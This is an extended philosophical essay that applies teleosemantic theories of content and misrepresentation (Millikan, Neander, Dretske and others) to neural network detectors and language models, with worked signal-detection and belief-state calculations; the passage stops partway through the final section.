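Most parts can do their job only in suitable surroundings. Millikan uses "Normal", capitalized, for the circumstances that explain how earlier parts of the same kind succeeded on the occasions that led to their survival. An egg within reach is a Normal condition for a sperm, although most sperm never reach an egg. Danger is a Normal condition for the beaver's splash, even if most splashes are false alarms. *Biofunctions* (Millikan, 2021) mentions a reflex that makes human infants stop breathing and go into a kind of hibernation in very cold water. The reflex hardly ever serves its function today, but Millikan sees no reason to deny that it has one.

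*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that to identify the normal conditions for a mouse's dispositions, we have to look at the conditions mice were in when those dispositions actually helped them survive. Defining normal conditions as average ones fails because the average condition in the universe is nearly empty space close to absolute zero. Averaging only over the conditions mice live in also fails, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the remaining mouse's behaviour under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Normal conditions can't be the best ones either, since the best world for a mouse has no cats in it.

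The Normal conditions for a detector in a network are those present in the training examples where its response helped to lower the loss. If training selected a horse detector because it helped on pictures of horses in daylight, then the presence of a horse and good light are both Normal conditions for it, however rarely they occur after training.

This also helps with the cow at night. If the training pictures included no such cows, "horse or cow at night" fits all the detector's past successes as well as "horse" does. Millikan discusses a similar case in male hoverflies, which follow a rule that converts the motion of a spot across the eye into a turn that will intercept a passing female. Suppose no male had ever seen a female whose image moved clockwise at 500 to 510 degrees per second. A rule with an exception for those speeds would fit the past equally well, but the exception would not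 help explain why males caught females. She adds that her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Similarly, "or cow at night" adds nothing to the explanation of why training strengthened the detector, so its response to a cow can be an error even though training never selected against that response.

Millikan acknowledges that this argument assumes some properties are natural and others are artificial combinations. Anyone who thinks "horse" is no more natural than "horse or cow at night" will not accept that the longer description contains an idle part.

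### An alarm that should usually be wrong

Sperm fail because eggs are scarce, but a detector may fail often because its best setting produces many errors. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that respond to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, a set of neurons fires and the cockroach runs. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2014) says that this firing means roughly that a predator is near, and that it is probably false most of the time. The response was still selected because escaping an occasional predator helped cockroaches more than the many needless runs harmed them.

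A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that danger is present on 5% of occasions. Missing it costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and a correct response costs nothing. The detector receives a noisy reading *x*, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution centres on 0 when there is no danger and on 2 when there is. The alarm should go off whenever staying silent would cost more on average:

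0.05 × 100 × (density of *x* with danger) > 0.95 × 1 × (density of *x* without danger)

For these two bell curves, the density with danger divided by the density without it is e^(2x − 2). The alarm should go off when this ratio is greater than 0.95/5, or 0.19, which happens when *x* is above about 0.17. If the aim were to make as few errors as possible, both kinds of error would count equally, so the ratio would have to exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the threshold would be about 2.47. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 occasions, 50 of them dangerous.

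| | Threshold 0.17 | Threshold 2.47 | Alarm always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 48.3 | 15.9 | 50 |
| Dangers missed | 1.7 | 34.1 | 0 |
| False alarms | 411 | 6.4 | 950 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 89% | 29% | 95% |
| Total errors | 413 | 40 | 950 |
| Average cost per occasion | 0.58 | 3.41 | 0.95 |

The alarm with the lowest average loss makes about ten times as many errors as the most accurate alarm, but its average loss is about a sixth as large. Even an alarm that is always on has a lower average loss than the most accurate one. A process that reduces average loss would therefore lower the threshold from 2.47 towards 0.17. Each step would add false alarms, hundreds in total, and its benefit would come entirely from catching more dangers.

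Hoverflies show the same pattern. Millikan quotes the biologists Collett and Land, who found that males set off after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges as well as the occasional female. A male that stopped to examine each target would presumably lose the females. Engineers can create a similar imbalance in machine learning with a loss that counts a missed tumour, for example, 100 times as heavily as a false alarm.

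### Malfunction, bad luck and good design

When a part fails to do what it is for, the fault may lie in the part or in its circumstances. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan separates malformed devices, such as a deaf ear, from well-formed ones that fail because the conditions that let their ancestors succeed are missing. It is useful to call only the first kind of failure a "malfunction" and the second bad luck. The low threshold of 0.17 is good design, even though it makes false alarms common. Each false alarm is bad luck, because a well-formed detector happened to get a high reading when there was no danger.

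Clear malfunctions often come from damage. Engineers sometimes round a network's weights to save memory. If this moved the alarm's threshold from 0.17 to 1, the alarm would miss 16% of dangers instead of 3%, and its average loss would rise to 0.94. Stopping training early could leave the alarm in the same state, if its threshold started at 2.47 and had only fallen to 1. This case is harder to classify. The alarm isn't damaged, since it was never better, but it isn't well designed either, because further training would improve it without making the rest of the network worse. It seems reasonable to call this a malfunction as long as training had already strengthened the alarm because it caught dangers, since until then the alarm has no selected function to fail at.

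Training may never remove errors on rare cases. Suppose that one training picture in 100,000 shows a horse in a carnival costume, and that the network's loss on it is higher by 10 than on an ordinary picture. This adds only 0.0001 to the average loss. If learning to recognise the costume would raise the loss on each ordinary picture by 0.001, the average loss would rise, so training will not correct the error. This is good design by the standard of the training objective, but it may be poor design for the intended purpose if the network's users care a great deal about the rare case. If the training pictures contained no costumed horses, the error is bad luck rather than the result of such a trade-off.

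Limited capacity also forces trade-offs. No threshold can separate danger from safety perfectly on a single reading, because the two bell curves overlap. If the network had room for a second, independent reading and averaged the two, the best threshold would be about 0.58 and the average loss would fall from 0.58 to 0.31, but about 80% of the alarms would still be false. Millikan imagines a hoverfly whose nervous system, for engineering reasons, has to have a blind spot for certain speeds. Even if every healthy male has the blind spot, the mechanism is not for keeping him still when a female passes at one of those speeds. In both examples, even the best design possible within the limits makes errors, and they still count as errors. If a network has spare capacity and makes the same errors, limited capacity does not explain them.

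Changed conditions are the clearest case of bad luck. Suppose someone moves the trained alarm to a place where danger is present on only 0.5% of occasions. The best threshold there is about 1.34, but the alarm still uses a threshold of 0.17, so about 99% of its alarms are now false. The detector itself has not changed, though the people who moved it may have been mistaken about its intended purpose.

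An early part can become even less reliable when later parts correct its errors. In the horse network described earlier, for example, one detector cancels another's response to trams. In the alarm case, suppose a later part checks each alarm before the system acts, never rejects a real danger, and reduces the loss from a false alarm from 1 to 0.1. The threshold that minimizes expected loss for the first detector then falls to about −0.98. The detector will go off on 84% of safe occasions, and 94% of its alarms will be false. The pair works better than the single detector did, so the system as a whole is well designed. It is less obvious that the first detector is making errors, because the later part now responds to its alarm by checking for danger rather than as if danger were present.

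### Does the alarm ever make a mistake?

One could extend that last thought to the original alarm and say that the alarm is never wrong. At a reading of 0.17, the probability of danger is 1 in 101, where silence and alarm lead to the same average loss. Perhaps the alarm means only "danger is likely enough to act on", which is true every time it goes off. A formula in the chapter *Teleosemantics* may seem to support this. It makes a monkey's alarm call true when the hearers' response would be appropriate to their survival, and running from a 1% risk of a leopard is surely appropriate.

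This reply still allows for error. Suppose that damage lowers the threshold to −1, so that the alarm goes off at a reading where the probability of danger is only about 1 in 1,000. Danger is then not likely enough to act on, so the alarm is false even by the reply's own standard. A defender of the reply could say that "likely enough" just means "above the threshold, wherever that happens to be". The alarm could then never be false, but it would indicate only its own reading, not the danger that anyone needs to escape. Millikan rejects a similar description of the hoverfly. Males very reliably follow the rule "dart off after everything that takes up about half a degree of your field of view", but following that rule as such is not what helped their ancestors to reproduce.

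Training kept the detector because 48 of its alarms caught real dangers. If we took away those alarms and kept the 411 false ones, the detector would do only harm, and training would get rid of it. Training would favour the detector even more if we took away only the false alarms. The low probability of danger at the threshold explains why the detector is so sensitive, but not why it exists.

Perhaps the reply is about a different kind of content. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, define two kinds for systems in which a sender observes the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signals. A signal's informational content is the probability of each possible state of the world, given the signal. For the alarm, this is 10.5% danger and 89.5% no danger. A signal's functional content depends on how much each state of the world helps to keep the sender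 and receiver behaving as they do.

To calculate functional content, Shea and colleagues start from the best the receiver could do without any signals. Here, the best option is always to take cover, with an average loss of 0.95. They then count only the states in which the signal leads to a better result than this. Taking cover from a real danger has a loss of 0, which is better than the baseline, while taking cover for nothing has a loss of 1, which is worse. Danger therefore gets all the weight, and the alarm's functional content is "danger". They likewise conclude that the vervet monkey's snake call means "Snake!" even if many of the calls are false alarms.

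The reply is right about some internal states. If later parts of a network combine a state with other evidence and weigh the consequences themselves, the state is more like a probability estimate than an alarm. A language model's final output is an estimate of this kind. When it gives a word a probability of 5% and another word follows, it has not raised a false alarm. Its accuracy depends on how often words given that probability turn up over many predictions. So a researcher has to look at how the consumer uses the state. If the consumer acts just as it would if danger were certain, the state means danger, and a false alarm is a misrepresentation even when it is the correct inference from a misleading reading.

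Toy models would be a good way to test these distinctions, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a small network with a deliberately biased internal detector for this purpose. It would not be hard for a researcher to give a network the noisy readings, force its decision through a single unit, and vary the penalty for a miss from 1 to 100 times the penalty for a false alarm. If the account above is right, the unit's threshold should fall from about 2.47 to about 0.17 as the penalty for misses rises. At the lower threshold, the unit would activate on about nine safe occasions for every dangerous one. The researcher could then raise the threshold to 1 and resume training. A return to 0.17 would show that training maintains the false alarms as part of the policy with the lowest expected loss, and that they are not left over from an unfinished run.

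### Wrong in the same way every time

Only about one alarm in ten is right. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Angela Mendelovici (2012) asks whether a state could be wrong every time and still be useful. She borrows the distinction between reliability and validity from statistics. The SAT, an American college entrance test, would be reliable but not valid if it gave a student much the same score each time and predicted success in college poorly. Similarly, a mental state may respond to the same things in the same way every time and always be mistaken about them, which she calls reliable misrepresentation.

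Her main example is colour. Some philosophers think physical objects do not have the colours they seem to have. If they are right, every experience of an object as red is mistaken, but these experiences are still useful because people can, for example, find their red car in a car park by looking for red.

Mendelovici's first definition of reliable misrepresentation required only that most or all of a state's uses be false, and Artiga pointed out that the cockroach's neurons meet that condition without causing trouble for teleosemantics. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepts the correction and revises the definition. Every use of the state to describe something must now be false, and those uses must reliably correlate with a particular kind of situation. She also doubts that ordinary false alarms are reliable in this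 sense, since many different things can set them off. In the signal-detection example, the alarm goes off on a random 43% of the safe occasions.

A state that was selected for a function can be wrong every time after conditions change. Toads snap at long, thin objects that move in the direction of their length. Artiga describes a toad that grows up in a laboratory where the only moving dark things are food pellets, and says that it will misrepresent them all its life. Mendelovici replies that this situation is unstable because the pellets feed the toads, so after enough generations of selection the state will represent pellets and be correct.

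Artiga and Mendelovici agree that, under teleosemantics, a state cannot have been both useful and always wrong throughout the selection that shaped it, because its content would be whatever explained its usefulness. Artiga thinks this merely restates the theory, but Mendelovici thinks it is a serious defect, because a theory of what experiences represent should not be able to settle whether tomatoes have colours.

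Her objection seems weaker for networks. People have some independent reason to think their experience represents redness, since the tomato looks red to them, but researchers have no comparable access to what a network's state represents. Suppose every training picture labelled "horse" shows a zebra. The network learns to answer "horse" for these pictures, and it has a state that responds to zebras every time. Judged by its intended purpose, the network is always wrong. But zebras explain all of the state's successes, so on this theory the state represents zebras and is always right. The alarm still means "danger" even though 89% of its uses are false, because the other 11% explain why it is there. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has correctly identified what a state or signal represents.

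The toads' situation is unstable only because selection continues, but developers often stop training a network before deploying it. Suppose a zoo takes a network trained on pictures of real horses and uses it, without further training, to monitor a zebra enclosure. If the network classifies every zebra as a horse, no later selection will make its horse state represent zebras instead. The network and its copies will keep making the same mistake for as long as anyone runs them there.

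## What exactly is represented: text, world or surface cue

The network is wrong about the zoo's zebras only if its horse state means "horse". If the state means "horse-shaped outline", it is correct for every zebra. Philosophers have argued for decades over how to choose between such meanings, usually with the example of a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Many such things in a pond are flies, but the frog also snaps at a small dark pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. The visual state that triggered that snap was false if it meant "fly" or "frog food", and true if it meant "something small, dark and moving".

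Selection doesn't obviously favour one of these contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fodor's example of a pond in which all flies, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies there would be as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so evolution would have favoured both equally. Neander pointed out that the problem remains even without this perfect overlap, because selection favours whole chains of effects. In her example, an altered form of haemoglobin helped antelopes take up more oxygen, so they could climb to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Each step helped the new haemoglobin spread, so each could arguably count as its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them and get fed.

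### Bacteria and a bar magnet

Fred Dretske found the same difficulty in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria live only where there is little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align with magnetic north and so direct them down into the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", but whether this is one depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. It seems to be a mistake if their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free sediment. But they may only have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and they still did that correctly when the bar magnet changed the field.

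The bacteria detect oxygen-free water only through the magnetic field, so any selection for finding the water was also selection for following the field. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, the problem of explaining how a state can represent something distant when it responds directly to something nearer. People clearly do represent distant things, since someone who sees a chair across the room would not walk over and sit on it without representing it as a solid object. Giving the bacteria a second detector, say for light, would not solve the problem, because their internal state could still represent "magnetic north or reduced light" instead of oxygen-free water.

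In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby cues could be what it represents instead. This requirement would imply that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent, which is hard to believe, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it. The requirement would also exclude any network that its developers have stopped training, since such a network responds to whatever cues it has already learned.

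### What the consumer needs and what the producer detects

Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at its consumer, the mechanisms that use it. In the frog, these mechanisms aim and launch the tongue, and their function is to supply food. They succeeded in the past when the visual state coincided with food, so the state means "frog food here now" and is false when a pellet triggers it. The state does not represent light or retinal images, because those never fed the frog. By the same reasoning, the bar magnet causes a real error in the bacteria, because their swimming mechanism needed oxygen-free water.

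The main objection is that this makes contents far too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow could kill the frog, so past successes also required healthy food and the absence of crows. But it seems absurd to include crows in what the frog's visual system represents. Millikan replies that the state could have this content only if the visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, which it isn't. This excludes crows, but the frog cannot detect nutrition directly either. It can only detect a small dark shape that often goes with food, and if most flies are healthy, the shape goes with healthy food too. The reply therefore seems incomplete, and it moves Millikan closer to the view she is usually contrasted with.

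On that view, which is Neander's, a state's content depends on what its producer was selected to respond to. The frog's visual system was selected for going into a certain state in response to certain visible features. It could not have been selected for responding to nutritional value, because nutritional value has never had any effect on it. The state therefore means "something small, dark and moving". Neander avoids the problem of distal content by adding that if a system responds to a nearby cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, the distant one is the content. The frog's eye responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it, so the state is about the object. This rule wouldn't make the bacteria's state about oxygen, though, because the lack of oxygen doesn't cause the magnetic field.

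Neander's view fits the way scientists explain vision, in which the brain works out an object's visible features before anything deeper about it. The usual objection is that it leaves too little room for error, because on this view a frog that eats pellets has represented every one correctly. Neander can still count some snaps as errors. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and these are not small, dark, moving objects of the right kind. But the pellet case was what made many people want a theory of error. Ganson raises another objection, arguing that animals judge distance partly from cues that are statistically related to it without being caused by it, and Neander's theory doesn't seem to let those states represent distance at all.

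A few philosophers accept that nothing settles what such a state represents. Daniel Dennett accepted this for cases like the frog, and David Papineau accepted it for creatures without beliefs and desires, though he later changed his mind. Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's content is mildly indeterminate, like the boundary of a vague word, and that this explains why experts still disagree about it. One version of this view calls a state mistaken only when it is false under every reasonable candidate content. The frog's state is then correct when caused by a fly, mistaken when caused by a hand, and undetermined when caused by the pellet. The main worry is that the indeterminacy might spread to human thought, where "there is a fly" and "there is something small and dark" are plainly different beliefs. Bergman thinks there are good reasons to expect that it doesn't. Even if he is right,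 a researcher who accepts this view can't say whether a state is mistaken when it is true under some candidate contents and false under others.

### A detector that never saw the difference

The horse detector is in much the same position as the frog. Suppose that in the training pictures every horse had a horse-shaped outline and nothing else did. Cows at night also have this outline, but they never appeared. The previous section argued that "horse or cow at night" contains an idle part, since cows at night played no role in the detector's past successes. That argument doesn't rule out "horse-shaped outline", because the detector responded to the outline each time it succeeded.

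Let *h(x)* be 1 if picture *x* shows a horse and 0 otherwise, and let *o(x)* be 1 if it contains the outline and 0 otherwise. On every training picture,

h(x) = o(x)

The loss compares the network's output with one of these numbers. Because the numbers are always equal, the loss and its gradient at any given setting of the weights are the same whichever number the engineers had in mind. Training would have produced the same network at every step if they had wanted an outline detector. We therefore cannot tell from the training objective and these pictures alone which property the detector is for.

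The three views differ on whether the detector's response to the cow is a mistake. On Millikan's view, it depends on what the later layers used the response for. If they produced the label "horse", and people had given that label to pictures because they showed horses, then the presence of a horse explains the successes and the response to the cow is a mistake. If they only controlled whether a robot steered around a large animal, neither the species nor the exact outline mattered, and the response is correct. On Neander's view, the response is also correct, because the detector was selected to respond to the outline, which the cow has. Those who accept indeterminacy will say it is undetermined whether the response to the cow is correct, though they can still say that a response to a teacup would be a mistake.

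Adding a single picture to the training set can change this. Suppose the picture shows a cow at night, labelled "cow", and the network confidently answers "horse". The loss is then high, but it would have been low if the target had been the outline. Reducing that loss can make the detector sensitive to something else, such as the shape of the head. If it does, even Neander's theory will give the detector a content that excludes most cows at night. The views therefore disagree most about detectors for which two properties always occurred together in the training data, which a researcher with access to the data can check.

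### Can a model trained on text represent the world?

For a language model, text is the nearby cue and the world is the distant thing. The model receives words, and its training objective compares its predictions with more words, so a state that seems to be about Paris might only be about how people use the word "Paris". The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised this worry about older AI systems in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who would only ever find symbols that led to other symbols. Since language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, named the new version after them. They ask whether any of a model's internal states refer to things in the world independently of how people interpret them. Their main argument has four steps:

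1. People write text after perceiving and acting on the world, so text carries information about the world, and a model trained on it acquires states that carry some of this information.
2. Developers then fine-tune the model by rewarding answers that people judge to be, among other things, factually accurate.
3. States that carry information about the world help to produce accurate answers, and fine-tuning keeps or strengthens them for that reason.
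4. These states therefore have the selected function of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent when they fail to do so.

Step 1 seems safe. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from what others say or write, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models are connected to the world in a similar way, through what people say or write. They add that a model that often makes things up can still have states selected for carrying information about the world, much as a sperm's tail has a function that it rarely performs.

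The harder question is whether fine-tuning can do what steps 2 to 4 require. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that indirect links to the world are no obstacle, but finds it odd that a relatively minor adjustment at the end of training could determine whether a model's states have content, when most of the model's abilities come from earlier training on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that what makes a model impressive and what its states mean are separate questions. This reply is reasonable, since a frog's visual state can be about food without being impressive. The objection has also weakened because fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post.

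They argue more tentatively that training on text may sometimes be enough on its own. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations themselves, so a model with limited capacity may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. The researchers found directions in its activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

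This shows that the model uses the states, but not that they represent a board. In Othello, the moves so far determine the position, so "this square is mine" and "the moves so far have a certain pattern" have the same truth value in every possible game. No training data could separate them, whereas a picture of a cow at night could separate "horse" from "horse-like outline", because the cow can have the outline without being a horse. On Millikan's approach, one can say that the later layers needed information about which moves were legal, and that the position determines this. On Neander's approach, the model was only ever sensitive to lists of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games have strict rules, and that in ordinary text this kind of content probably arises only in limited areas.

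### Truth or the approval of raters

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, accepts the same general theory of content but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a model trained only on text represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together. Fine-tuning shifts what the states represent towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of the model's answers. On this view, the states never represent the world itself, though the paper adds that a system may not need states that do so in order to understand things.

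The disagreement is about what explains the reward. Suppose raters judge answers from memory and hold true beliefs on 95 questions out of 100. A model that always gives the true answer wins their approval 95 times, while one that always matches their beliefs wins it 100 times. Here the comparison with the frog supports the ICML paper. A pellet doesn't feed the frog, so it is easy to see why the frog's state is about food. But a false answer that the raters believe earns the same reward as a true one, so in this respect the raters' belief corresponds to food.

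However, raters don't always work from memory. If they look up each answer in a reliable atlas, they won't reward a popular but false one, and the facts about geography help to explain which states training kept. Williams's point that fine-tuning penalises false answers because they are false therefore holds when raters check, but the ICML paper seems closer to the truth when they don't. So the same model may have states about the world in subjects where raters consulted good sources, and states about common opinion elsewhere.

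In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats the whole language model as a scientific model and argues that it represents a class of appropriate writing that its makers have constructed. That class could include false sentences if the makers count them as appropriate.

### Is borrowed contact enough?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects more broadly that the connection with the world stays in the raters, however careful they are. Cojocariu grants that training is a kind of selection, but contrasts it with the frog's evolution. The frog's ancestors went hungry if their detectors failed, so what selected them, what they represented and what they needed all belonged to the world they lived in. A language model learns from text, takes its standard of success from raters, and needs only to produce suitable language. The raters compare its answers with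 what they know and send back a number.

Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from being connected to it now. The frog's detector stops firing when someone takes the fly away, but text alone can activate a model's fire state, with no fire present. To show why this matters, he imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means deadly vacuum, and "heavy" and "light" change meaning in the weaker gravity. The model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text by people who have lived there.

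The example shows that changes in the world affect the model's states only through text, and slowly, but it doesn't clearly show that those states have no content about the world. A settler who had slept through the journey to Mars might also suggest a walk in the fresh air, and people would say she was mistaken about where she was. Cojocariu compares the model with a map of Earth carried to Mars, and elsewhere with a map drawn from other maps. But a map drawn from other maps is still about the places it shows, and can be wrong about them.

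Unlike the model, the settler will correct herself as soon as she looks out of a window. If content requires this kind of present connection, Cojocariu is right about models that handle only text. But theories of selected function don't require it, as Millikan's example of the infant reflex for cold water shows, and requiring it would deny content to many human thoughts about ancient cities and enriched uranium. Cojocariu can answer that humans learned their first words through direct contact with things, and that their thoughts about distant things build on this. The real disagreement is over whether a system without that foundation can have thoughts about distant things.

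His objection does show that a language model's standard of success comes from people. This raises the same worry about circularity as functions that depend on designers' intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are asking whether a model's states have content, and can assume that people's states do. They hold that the model has content of its own, but they don't claim that this content could have arisen without people. The objection also applies less well to newer robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe models trained on images, language and records of movement together, in which some internal states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings successfully.

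### Structure that a model uses

One could look for a match between how a model's states are arranged and how things in the world are arranged, instead of tracing the causes of those states. Researchers have found many such matches. In several language models, the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" differ from each other in roughly the way the colours do. In others, a probe can read the latitude and longitude of a city from the activations for its name. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* counts such findings as strong evidence that language models represent the world.

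Williams thinks that the match alone proves very little, because almost any two collections of things match in some way. Distances between the states of a frog's neurons might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Cojocariu makes the related point that an AI-generated picture of a cat can have the same structure as a photograph without depicting any particular cat. Williams therefore requires that the model exploit the match. Its later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the states, and its success at its task must depend on how closely those relations mirror the thing represented.

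There is some evidence of the required sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues, whose experiments Williams describes, studied how models name capitals. In certain layers, the models changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to the activations. When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", the model's likely answer moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding the vector is at most part of the mechanism.

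Success is harder to test, because text has a structure of its own. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar sentences, a model could copy the pattern of the words, and its states would match the colours only because the words do. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's states represent the world or only patterns in text. In text, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Performance has to be measured by next-word prediction for a model trained only on text, and by how often its answers are true for a model fine-tuned for truth.

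In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from the correct coordinates of a city, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they measured true answers in models trained only to predict text, and they didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the word patterns. Their result shows that the spatial arrangement, or something closely tied to it, matters to the output, but it leaves open whether the model uses that arrangement or the word patterns.

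Mallory's analysis of an older and simpler system suggests that the earliest stage of a language model may represent the contexts in which words appear. Word embeddings are lists of numbers, one for each word, that place words with similar uses close together. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to Word2Vec, an algorithm that makes embeddings by adjusting each word's numbers so that they help to predict the words around it. Word2Vec has no fine-tuning to complicate the analysis, according to Umeå University's announcement of a talk by Mallory with the same title. Mallory concludes that the embeddings, like a beaver's splash, both describe something and direct what the system does next, and that they describe the contexts in which a word appears.

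This is a natural result for Word2Vec, since the later step needs only information about neighbouring words. It does not show what the deeper layers of a large model represent, because those layers could compute facts about the world as an intermediate step in predicting words.

### A popular falsehood

We can apply all of these views to one case. Suppose most people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that in the training text "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" 20%. A model that gives the two words these probabilities has an average loss of about 0.50 on the next word, while one that gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5% has an average loss of about 2.41. Training therefore favours the falsehood, as with the flat-Earth pamphlet, except that here the model isn't imitating an unusual writer.

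Suppose also that the model has a general step for turning countries into capitals, and that for Australia this step produces a state that leads to "Sydney". Developers then fine-tune a copy of the model, using raters who ask it for the capitals of many countries and check every answer in an atlas. The raters happen not to ask about Australia. The fine-tuning strengthens the general step, but both models still give "Sydney" a high probability. The table shows how each view would judge the Sydney state in each model.

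| View | Trained on text only | Fine-tuned with the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan (what the consumer needs) | Correct | Mistaken |
| Neander (what the producer responds to) | Correct | Correct |
| Accepting indeterminacy | Correct | Undetermined |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Undetermined | Mistaken |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Correct | Correct |
| Cojocariu | Undetermined | Undetermined |
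| Williams | Undetermined until tested | Undetermined until tested |
| Mallory | Correct | Undetermined |

Some of these entries extend a view beyond the cases it was made for. Neander's theory concerns perception, and applied here it would imply that the state represents the words of the prompt, which the model has read correctly in both cases. Mallory's analysis covers only the association of "Sydney" with its contexts, so it provides no answer once fine-tuning has changed the model. The entry for Cojocariu's view is "undetermined" because, on that view, the state isn't about Australia and so can't be right or wrong about it.

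Several views call the state correct in the model trained only on text, even though the sentence it leads to is false. The horse detector's two candidate properties always occurred together in training, but in this model's training text the most common continuation, "Sydney", differed from the true one, "Canberra", and the loss rewarded the common one. Even a philosopher who accepts indeterminacy can therefore rule out "Sydney is the capital" as the content. The state could still be about common wording or common belief, but it is correct either way. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about efficient prediction also suggests that the state is correct, because the writers' beliefs about Australia produced these sentences. But they allow that some models trained only on text may have world-involving content, so their entry stays open.

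Williams's caution also applies here because different internal states can produce the same output. A model trained only on text could represent Canberra as Australia's capital and then, in a later layer, change the answer to match writers who get it wrong. It would have a correct state about the world and still give "Sydney" a high probability. We need Williams's experiment on the internal structure to distinguish this model from one that only stores word pairs, and so to say which state to judge.

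Calling the fine-tuned model mistaken about Australia depends on the raters having checked answers against an atlas. Because they rewarded the general step for naming real capitals, its answer for Australia is a failure at what it was most recently selected to do. If the raters had instead worked from memory and shared the popular belief, the reward would have followed their opinions, and there would be a much stronger case for calling the same state, with the same weights, correct. A researcher who wants to call it an error therefore needs to know how the raters checked the answers, and can't learn this by examining the activations.

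## Computing a standard of correctness from the training objective

Whether the Sydney state was a mistake depended on how the raters had checked their answers, which nobody could determine from the activations. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the program that generates the training data. If training then lowers only the prediction loss, they can calculate the best possible prediction at every point and what a perfect reasoner would have to infer from the data to make it. They can then compare that inference with the network's activations. If a training objective can ever supply a standard of correctness for internal states, it should be able to in this setting.

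### The prediction with the lowest expected loss

Let *p(x)* be the true probability that symbol *x* comes next in some context, and *q(x)* the probability that the network gives it. The network's expected loss is the average of −log *q(x)*, weighted by how often each symbol really follows. It splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) is the average of −log *p(x)*. It measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the network. The divergence D(p‖q) is the average of log(*p(x)*/*q(x)*). It is zero when the network's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. The true distribution is therefore the only prediction that minimizes the expected loss.

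Suppose that "a" follows a certain context 70% of the time and "b" follows it 30% of the time. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.61, which is also the expected loss of a network that gives "a" a probability of 0.7. The expected loss rises to 0.69 if the network gives "a" a probability of 0.5, and to 0.76 if it is overconfident and gives "a" a probability of 0.9.

Not every objective determines a best probability. The objective in the alarm example determined only when it was best to sound the alarm. Also, the "true" distribution describes only the data, so the best prediction in the flat-Earth pamphlet is still "flat", even though that is false.

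### False but well formed

Suppose that a hidden process is always in one of two states, A or B. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then emits a symbol that matches its state ("a" for A, "b" for B) with probability 0.8. The network sees only the symbols. An ideal observer is a reasoner who draws the best possible conclusions from the evidence given. Here, it also knows these probabilities and uses them to keep track of how likely each state is. Researchers call the resulting list of probabilities a belief state, or a belief for short. If the first two symbols are both "a", the ideal observer reasons as follows:

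1. Before any symbol appears, A and B are equally likely, so the belief in A is 0.5.
2. State A produces "a" four times as often as B does, so the first "a" raises the belief in A to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80.
3. The process may switch before the next symbol, so the belief falls to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.
4. The second "a" raises it to (0.74 × 0.8)/(0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), or about 0.92.

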